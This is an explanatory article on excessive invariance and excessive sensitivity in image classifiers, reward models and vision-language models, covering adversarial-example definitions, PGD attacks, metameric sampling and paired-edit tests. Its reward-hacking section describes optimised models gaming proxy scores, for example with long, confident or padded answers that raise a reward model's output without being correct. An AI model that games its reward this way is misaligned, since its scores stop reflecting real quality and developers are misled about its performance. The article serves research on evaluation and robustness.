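# Excessive Invariance and Excessive Sensitivity: Two Failures of Learned Concepts

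## What the two failures are

Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity are two ways a machine-learning model can get a concept wrong. A model is excessively invariant when its output stays the same after a change to the input that would make people call it something different. It is excessively sensitive when its output changes even though people would still call the input the same thing. Researchers developed the distinction for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, but it also applies to language models and to the models that developers use to score other models' answers.

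MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of single handwritten digits, can illustrate both failures. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and changing 20 of these 784 pixels in an image of a 3 can make people read it as a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) built such an image in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and a classifier with excessive invariance still outputs 3 for it. A search program can also shift the brightness of many pixels in the original 3 by amounts too faint to notice, in a pattern tuned against an ordinary classifier. People still read a 3, but the classifier may show excessive sensitivity and output 8.

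A *learned concept* is a category or quality that a model has picked up from examples, such as "digit 3" or "good answer", and expresses as a label or a score. The *human label* is the judgement that competent people give an input, and it is the standard of correctness. Papers call the source of this label the *oracle*. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people who sometimes disagree. Tramèr and colleagues count a digit's label as changed only when at least 70% of their panel agree on the same new digit.

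A *label-preserving change* is an edit that leaves the human label as it was, such as moving a digit slightly to the left. A *label-changing change* alters the human label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call these "nuisance" and "semantic" perturbations. The terms don't refer to the size of an edit, which is a poor guide to whether the label changes. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), compares two edits to a photograph of a tennis ball. Removing the ball, so that "strawberry" became the better label, changed the image by 23.2 in Euclidean distance between pixel values, less than the 24.3 of a nearly imperceptible edit.

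### The formal definitions

Let $f$ be a classifier that assigns one of a fixed set of classes to an input $x$, where $x$ is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. Let $O$ be the oracle, which returns the human label for each input, or the "garbage" class ⊥ if people cannot place the input in any of the classes, such as a scribble among digits. Let $\|x^* - x\|$ be the distance between an original input $x$ and an edited input $x^*$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance allowed. Distance can be measured with different norms. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the pixels that changed, so the 3 that became a 5 is at distance 20. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance.

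Tramèr and colleagues start from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, so that $f(x) = O(x)$. An edited input $x^*$ is a *sensitivity-based adversarial example* if

- $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, and
- $\|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon$.

The input is called "adversarial" because somebody builds it on purpose to produce a mistake. The two conditions do not include the oracle, so the definition relies on the assumption that every change of size $\varepsilon$ or less preserves the label. Jacobsen and colleagues write out the missing condition, $O(x^*) = O(x)$, in their 2019 paper.

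An edited input $x^*$ is an *invariance-based adversarial example* if

- $f(x^*) = f(x)$,
- $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq$ ⊥, and
- $\|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon$.

The garbage class clause ensures that there is always a correct digit for the classifier to have missed. Without it, a 3 scrawled over until nobody could read it would count as a failure of the concept if the classifier still output 3, even though a digit classifier can't answer "none of these".

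Another difference between the definitions is that invariance-based examples take more human work to check. Once a researcher has accepted the assumption about $\varepsilon$, a computer can search for sensitivity-based examples using only the classifier. Somebody has to look at the edited input and label it to confirm an invariance-based example. Tramèr and colleagues automated part of the search for these examples, but found that a person editing images by hand did better.

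In general, a model's sensitivity and its invariance do not determine each other, and a model can have one failure or both. A classifier that outputs 3 for every image is totally invariant and has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, since its output never changes. Jacobsen and colleagues use this constant classifier in the 2019 paper to argue that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance each need attention. Their example of a model with both failures is a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix. Its sensitivity depends on the direction that the matrix stretches most, and its invariance depends on the directions that the matrix flattens.

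### One mistake, two descriptions

The distance bound matters because, as Jacobsen and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper, without it the same misclassified input can count as either failure, depending on which correctly classified input it is compared with.

Suppose people call a rod "long" if it measures at least 50 cm, but a model has learned a threshold of 56 cm. The model correctly labels both rods in the test set, which measure 44 cm and 58 cm. However, it labels a 54 cm rod "short", while people call it long.

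| Starting rod | Edit that gives 54 cm | Human label | Model's label | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 cm | 4 cm shorter | long, still long | long, now short | excessive sensitivity |
| 44 cm | 10 cm longer | short, now long | short, still short | excessive invariance |

The model makes one mistake, on one rod. The mislabeled input $x^*$ equals both $x_1 + \Delta x_1$ and $x_2 + \Delta x_2$. Going from $x_1$ to $x^*$ changes the model's label but not the human label, while going from $x_2$ to $x^*$ changes the human label but not the model's.

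A bound settles the matter by limiting which inputs can be compared. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 cm, the 58 cm rod is close enough to serve as a reference point and the 44 cm rod is too far away, so the mistake is only a case of excessive sensitivity. The bound also rules out a trivial attack that Tramèr and colleagues describe. Without a bound, an attacker given an image of an 8 could search for any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 and present this ordinary test error as an invariance-based adversarial example.

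The bound works in the rod example because every change within it is label-preserving. Stretching the 44 cm rod by 5 cm gives 49 cm, which people still call short, and cutting the 58 cm rod by 5 cm gives 53 cm, which they still call long. Tramèr and colleagues note that the two failures are well separated under this condition, because any invariance-based example must lie further away than $\varepsilon$. Adding a 49 cm rod to the test set breaks the condition. The model labels that rod correctly too, and it lies exactly 5 cm from the mistaken one, on the other side of the human boundary, so both descriptions fit the mistake again even with the bound.

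A synthetic task in the 2019 paper illustrates why researchers keep two notions rather than one list of mistakes. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The correct label is the sphere the point lies on. Jacobsen and colleagues took a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It scores nearly 100% on test data.

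An attacker can start from a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses, and enlarge the ten it ignores to compensate, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the output flips to "inner". This is a sensitivity-based attack. In an invariance-based attack, the attacker starts from a point on the inner sphere and enlarges only the ten ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, while the output remains "inner". Both attacks exploit the same ten coordinates and end at a point on the outer sphere that the classifier labels "inner". But neither works from the other's starting sphere, so a tester who tried only changes that preserve the true label would find no fault around the inner sphere.

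### Reward models

Many learned concepts come out as a number. The case that matters most for training language models is the *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score answers, and whose scores developers then use to train another model or to select among its answers. To build one, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from the 1950s, converts the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers $a$:

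$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the probability is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 also give about 73%. No single score is therefore right or wrong, and a failure of the reward model has to show up in a pair of answers. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that even a well-trained reward model gives scores that are at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

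The definitions carry over with two substitutions. Human judgement of quality replaces the human label, and a tolerance $t$ stands in for exact equality, because two real-valued scores almost never coincide. A reward model is excessively sensitive when two equally good answers get scores more than $t$ apart. It is excessively invariant when one answer is better than the other and their scores lie within $t$. (If the worse answer scores higher by more than $t$, the score has responded to the difference, in the wrong direction.)

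Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, give an example in which both failures appear. The prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The singles and doubles events had several winners, and any of them is a correct answer. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave the following scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 |
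| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 |

Djokovic and Farah are equally correct answers, but their scores differ by 18 points. The scores for Strýcová and Hsieh, who won the same doubles title, differ by 6.5. Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. At the tolerance of 3 that they use for this model, Farah also ties with Sock and Hingis, neither of whom won, so in these cases the score does not separate a right answer from a wrong one. To measure how often each failure occurs, they define *specificity*, the probability that two equally good answers get the same score within the tolerance, and *discriminative ability*, the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher.

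Excessive invariance in a score has other names. *Reward Blindness* (2026) uses its title phrase for errors that do not change the reward, such as a mistake in a database query that happens to leave the query's output unchanged.

Human judgment is a less reliable standard for scores than for digits. People asked to choose between two correct answers that name different Wimbledon winners may well have a favourite. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context, subjective interpretation or bias, and argue that average preferences between equally useful answers should usually be equal. That seems right for questions of fact, but it is much harder to tell whether two essays or two pieces of advice are equally good.

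### Optimising against a score

A score becomes an *optimisation target* when someone uses search or training to make it as high as possible. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 keeps the first. The language model does not change unless developers then train it on the winning answers. Even so, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference.

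Policy-gradient training changes the language model. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi$, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. One step of a common version samples several answers $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, scores them, subtracts the average score $\bar{r}$, and then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

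The gradient term is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more probable. The average of the four scores above is 0.425, so the weights on the four answers are +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. The step pushes towards the answers with positive weights and away from the others, in proportion to the size of each weight. If all four answers had the same score, every weight would be zero and the step would change nothing. Human judgement enters this calculation only through the scores.

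The methods differ in how far they can shift a model's answers from those it originally gave. Best-of-N can only return an answer the model could already produce in N tries. Policy-gradient training repeats its step many thousands of times and can arrive at answers the original model would almost never have given. Researchers track this shift with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert notes that policy-gradient training typically leads to a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the model close to the original.

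### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, or at the expense of it. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeating rare words that happen to raise a reward model's output. In overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A model that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, but its score no longer tracks the goal, usually after a period in which both rose together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains this by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. In its account, the reward model is an imperfect proxy, so optimising its value too far can reduce real performance.

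Formal definitions of reward hacking are stricter than the everyday one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Few proxies meet this condition. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy and a true reward can meet it only if one of them is constant. A constant proxy, like the constant classifier, cannot be exploited but is useless.

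*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, counting it as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some ordinary base policy. In its traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed. The optimised self-driving cars block the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps stop completely. Average speed rises, but the true reward falls below that of typical human driving.

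*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a case of best-of-N sampling in which a learned reward model placed one answer at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it had scored. The answer was long and contained several steps of mathematical reasoning, but its result was wrong and it ignored the required format. The score alone does not show whether the reward model was too sensitive, too invariant, or both. A tester could cut the padding and leave the wrong result in place, and a sharp fall in the score would point to excessive sensitivity to length. The tester could then separately correct the result in the original answer and leave the padding. If the score hardly moved, that would point to excessive invariance to whether the answer is right.

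## Testing image classifiers for each failure

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the standard test of an image classifier for excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced *metameric sampling* in a 2018 paper to test for excessive invariance.

| | Projected gradient descent | Metameric sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | one test image | two test images of different classes |
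| Holds fixed | the maximum distance from the test image, ε | the classifier's output |
| Tries to change | the classifier's output | what the picture shows |
| Produces | a percentage, with no human involved | pictures that somebody has to label |

### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss.

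The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction. PGD takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack runs as follows:

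1. Add random noise within the limit to the original image, which gives the starting point $x^0$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and keep only its sign for each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection, $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and then perhaps start again from new noise.

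Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the limit is 8. The pixel may take any value from 92 to 108. If the noise puts it at 105 and each step is 2, two brightening steps would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD as a standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

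### Robust accuracy

*Robust accuracy* is the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound, because an attack can miss harmful edits that exist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a defence called FTA2C on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy is 86.36% on unaltered images, 60.44% under FGSM, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% under 100 steps.

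Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-101 classifier had 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 42.2% under AutoAttack.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD as a defence. In *adversarial training*, each step attacks the images, then trains the classifier on the attacked versions with their original labels. Their best classifiers reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST. By the following year, stronger attacks had lowered these figures to 44.71% and 88.79%, according to *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018).

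*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. These are the most robust models on three of its tracks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Benchmark | Limit per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
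|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust classifier gets about 6 in 100 images wrong without an attack and another 18 wrong under attack. All three records and the newest model on the leaderboard date from 2024, so RobustBench shows no progress in 2025 or the first half of 2026. The last column somewhat overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, robust models lose 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the track, according to Bunzel.

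A perfect score on attacked images may be impossible because some attacks alter an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its original class. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data. Their best classifier got 73.71% of attacked images right, and the curves they fitted level off near 90% however much computing power goes into training. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that this classifier got wrong. Based on those labels, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class.

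In 39% of those 727 images, the classifier and most of the judges chose the same new label. The benchmark counts this as an error because it assumes that every change within the limit preserves the label. It would have marked a classifier as correct for missing the change, which is excessive invariance. Excluding the 727 images raises the best classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49%. There were only three judges, all from the team that ran the study, so any exact figure is uncertain, but the assumption clearly fails for some images at the usual limit.

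### Metameric sampling

In colour science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. Metameric sampling is a search for different images that give the same classifier output. This is hard with an ordinary network because it discards information layer by layer, and nobody can recover all the discarded information from its output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, which converts an image into a code of equal length and can convert any code back into an image.

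For a task with $C$ classes, the first $C$ numbers in the code are the *logits*, the raw scores that determine the class probabilities. The classifier ignores the rest. With 784 pixels and ten digits, it reads 10 numbers and discards 774. If $F$ is the network, $z_s$ the logits and $z_n$ the discarded numbers, then $F(x) = (z_s, z_n)$. To test the classifier on a 3 and a 7:

1. Run the 3 through the network and keep its logits, $z_s$.
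2. Run the 7 through the network and keep its discarded numbers, $\tilde{z}_n$.
3. Join them into one code and invert it: $x_{met} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$.

The new picture has exactly the same logits as the 3, so the classifier gives each of the ten digits the same probability as it did for the 3. If the logits captured everything that makes a 3 a 3, the picture would show a 3, perhaps with the slant or thickness of the 7. If it shows a 7, the classifier's output has stayed the same despite a change in the human label.

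Jacobsen and colleagues first tried this on a version of the two-spheres task with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. Their network, trained on half a million points, classified every training and validation point correctly. But in the plane through a data point and its metamer, they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the discarded numbers, did not fail this way in that plane, so the missing information was still in the code.

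On MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like the image that supplied the discarded numbers. The researchers could combine almost any content with any set of logits, leaving all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities unchanged. The network was still a competent classifier, getting 29.5% of ImageNet validation images wrong, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two common networks. The evidence consists of pictures, including a randomly drawn batch from ImageNet, and the effect is easy to see. But no panel labelled the pictures, so the paper gives no failure rate to compare with a robust-accuracy figure.

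To check that invertibility was not the cause, the team attacked a standard ResNet-152. They adjusted the pixels of one image for 3,000 gradient steps until its 1,000 logits approximately matched those of another image. The adjusted images still showed their original content, so the ResNet had the same failure.

Because the method sets no limit on distance, the result is an example of both failures, like the 54 cm rod in the earlier example. It shows excessive invariance compared with the image that supplied the logits, and excessive sensitivity compared with the image whose pixels the search adjusted. Tramèr and colleagues later built an invariance attack that does limit distance.

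### Why ordinary training permits it

Classifiers usually train on the *cross-entropy* loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues explain the failure through mutual information. $I(y; z)$ measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. If ten digits are equally common, a full answer is worth $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. An invertible network loses nothing, so the label information in the image splits exactly into two terms:

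$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s)$$

The first term is the information the logits carry about the label, and the second is the information the discarded numbers add once the logits are known. Cross-entropy training raises the first term. Once the logits carry all 3.3 bits, the second term is zero and training can't raise the first any further.

However, the discarded numbers may still be enough to identify the label, because an image can contain the same information twice. The researchers demonstrated this with shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST with one pixel added at the left border, in a position that indicates the digit. A network that reads only that pixel can classify every training image correctly and leave the shape of the digit among the discarded numbers, but it fails when the pixel is removed. Even on ordinary MNIST, a separate classifier trained on the discarded numbers had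 a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the logits.

Their remedy, the *independence cross-entropy loss*, adds a second classifier $D$, with its own parameters $\theta_{nc}$, that predicts the label from the discarded numbers:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\theta_{nc}} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i \log \tilde{F}(x)_i \; + \; \sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i \log D(z_n)_i$$

$\tilde{F}(x)_i$ is the probability of class $i$ according to the logits, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. For the second, training adjusts $D$ to predict the label from the discarded numbers as well as possible, and adjusts the main network to make $D$ fail. This should remove label information from the discarded numbers, while the first sum keeps it in the logits. Another term in the full loss pushes the logits and the discarded numbers towards statistical independence.

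The researchers prove that the remedy works if the discarded numbers contain no label information in the training data and the change in the test images adds none. The logits then hold all the label information left in the changed images.

In practice the first condition was not met, because the discarded numbers still held plenty of label information. After training with the new loss, a classifier using those numbers got 27.7% of MNIST test images wrong, far more than before but well below the roughly 90% expected from random guessing. The new loss still helped, since swapping in another image's discarded numbers now changed a digit's style but not its identity. Ordinary test error stayed at 0.38%.

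With the new loss, the invertible network's error on shiftMNIST without the telltale pixel fell from 57.09% to 34.73%. In a harder version, each digit has its own background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. Error fell from 73.71% to 59.99%, so the network still misread most digits. The experiments with the new loss all used versions of MNIST, and the method currently needs an invertible network.

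### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, relied mainly on human judges for their test. They started with white noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer) as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of the network. Once the activations match at one stage, they match at every later stage, including the final decision. Starting from noise also avoids metameric sampling's built-in bias towards the content of a second image.

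The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's better than chance, which they estimated from a million random pairs of images. They used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Online participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 category icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people got 88.8% of natural images right.

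Twenty-two people judged metamers from five standard networks, and 21 judged metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages well, but recognised those from the last stages at close to the guessing rate. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. So did two networks that recognise spoken words, in a test where 20 listeners chose among 793 words.

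These results show that the networks ignore differences that matter to people. But many of the metamers are not invariance-based adversarial examples, because they look like noise and so belong to the garbage class, ⊥. Participants could not report this because none of the 16 icons stood for ⊥. These metamers are weaker evidence of a faulty concept than a 7 that the classifier labels 3.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural photographs. A high robust accuracy can't replace an invariance test, because more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robust accuracy and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also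 compared two modified versions of the network AlexNet that were about equally robust, and people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's.

Networks also tended to fail to recognise each other's metamers, which suggests that much of the excess invariance is specific to each network. How well other networks recognised a set of metamers strongly predicted how well people did, so researchers can use networks to screen cheaply for bad metamers before paying human judges. *MAME* instead uses human feedback during the search for metamers.

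### Robust classifiers against human judges

Reznik and colleagues avoided noise-like pictures by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images of objects. They used all six possible pairs of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, a search adjusted BigGAN's inputs until one classifier gave high probability to class $A$ and the other to class $B$, for example "lion" and "race car". The search maximised the sum of the two log-probabilities and needed no gradients.

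The resulting set had 1,008 images over eight classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every image received ten judgements. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted them, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choices only about 50% of the time.

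The two classifiers in a pair always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average across the four has to be 50%. Each of the four also scored 50%, which the design did not guarantee. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier with human-like categories would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged less than 50%.

Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer measure of the general gap because they were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17 classifiers, too, robust accuracy under PGD had no significant relation to agreement with people.

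The search did not start from a photograph, so these mistakes cannot be classified as excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance. Robust accuracy covers only small neighbourhoods of natural photographs, and these images lie outside them, so a classifier can do well on one test and badly on the other. A deliberate search for failures also does not show how often a classifier makes such mistakes on natural photographs. Measuring that requires testing the classifier on a collection of them.

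This kind of test requires many human judgements. Reznik and colleagues needed 10,080 for 1,008 images, and testing a new classifier with its own blind spots would require new images and judgements. Other classifiers can help with the screening that Feather and colleagues suggest, but a typical robust classifier used in place of a person would have been wrong about a third of the time on Reznik's images.

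## Testing language and vision-language models for each failure

A distance limit like $\varepsilon$ is of little use for text, because changing one word can preserve or reverse a sentence's meaning. Testers of language models instead use *paired edits*, in which they write new versions of a question with a known answer. If a model changes its answer after a label-preserving edit, such as a paraphrase or a change of format, it is excessively sensitive. It is excessively invariant if it repeats its old answer after a small label-changing edit, which alters the right answer. The same method works on reward models, with a score in place of an answer.

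Vision-language models take both pictures and text, so testers can edit either. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) put two photographs side by side and asked questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?", with "left" and "right" as the options.

| Type of edit | Edit to the question | Edit to the picture | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving | "State which animal has longer fur." | brighten it | stays the same |
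| Label-changing | "Which animal has shorter fur?" | swap the two photographs | switches sides |

They score each pair for *consistency*. If $M(p)$ is the model's answer to version $p$, then

$$\text{cons}_{\text{preserving}} = \mathbb{1}[M(p_1) = M(p_2)], \qquad \text{cons}_{\text{changing}} = \mathbb{1}[M(p_1) \neq M(p_2)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always answers "left" gets a perfect score on the label-preserving pairs and zero on the others, like the constant classifier that always outputs 3. Neither formula checks whether an answer is right, so testers also need to report accuracy.

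Label-changing edits can make a question easier to guess. With three objects, one of them red, "Which object is red?" has one right answer and "Which object is not red?" has two. Guessing succeeds a third of the time on the original and two thirds of the time on the edited version. Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for this by rescaling any accuracy $s$ above the guessing rate $s_{\text{rand}}$:

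$$s_{\text{calib}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{rand}}}{1 - s_{\text{rand}}}$$

Suppose a model gets 70% of the original questions right and 80% of the negated ones. The rescaled scores are 0.55 and 0.40, so the model is worse at the negated questions. The same reversal occurred on MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

Across 22 models and seven datasets, the edits that hurt performance most were mostly ones that changed the correct answer. If a question has only two options and an edit changes which is correct, a model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong must have given the same answer both times, which is excessive invariance. The models in this study, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, are now several generations old.

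### Earlier paired tests

Niu and Bansal (2018) tested dialogue models for both failures in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, where "over-stability" means excessive invariance. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits included paraphrases and small grammar mistakes. Their "Should-Change" edits added a negation or replaced a word with its antonym.

Two papers from 2020 concentrated on label-changing edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually changing the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it gets every member right. This test catches models that rely on a shortcut, such as a word that happens to accompany one label throughout a dataset. The shortcut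 works on ordinary test examples, which come from the same source as the training data, but often fails on the edited versions.

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) used edited texts for training as well as testing. They paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, or negative ones into positive ones, without unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

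### Language-Guided Invariance Probing

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured both failures in nine models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Each model converts the picture $I$ and the caption $c$ into separate vectors, and the score $s(I, c)$ is the cosine of the angle between them.

Lee used 40,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection, each with five captions written by people. A program produced up to six paraphrases of each caption, for example by adding "a photo of" or using a synonym. It also produced up to six *flips* of each caption, each replacing one object, colour or number word with another of the same kind. The program produced about 1.2 million paraphrases but only 80,632 flips, because it could only flip captions that contained a word from Lee's lists.

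Three measures summarise the results. Here $c'$ is a paraphrase and $c^\dagger$ is a flip.

- The *invariance error* is the average of $|s(I, c) - s(I, c')|$. It is high when paraphrases move the score, so it measures excessive sensitivity.
- The *sensitivity gap* is the average of $s(I, c) - s(I, c^\dagger)$, or how far the score falls when the caption becomes wrong.
- The *positive rate* is the share of flips that score lower than the original caption. Random scores would give 0.5.

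The following scores are invented to show the calculation for one photograph.

| Caption | Score | Original score minus this score |
|---|---|---|
| a brown dog beside two chairs (original) | 0.300 | |
| a photo of a brown dog beside two chairs | 0.306 | −0.006 |
| In this image, a brown dog beside two chairs | 0.296 | 0.004 |
| a brown cat beside two chairs | 0.262 | 0.038 |
| a red dog beside two chairs | 0.285 | 0.015 |
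| a brown dog beside four chairs | 0.303 | −0.003 |

The invariance error is the average of 0.006 and 0.004, which is 0.005. The sensitivity gap is (0.038 + 0.015 − 0.003) / 3, or about 0.017. Two of the three flips score below the original, so the positive rate is 0.67.

These are Lee's results for six of the nine models, starting with the lowest invariance error:

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
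|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP large (384) | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP2 base (224) | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base (224) | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

Score ranges can differ between models, so the first two columns are best compared within each row. For EVA02-CLIP, the sensitivity gap is six times the invariance error, so a wrong word changes the score much more than a new phrasing does. For SigLIP2, the gap is only a fifth of the error.

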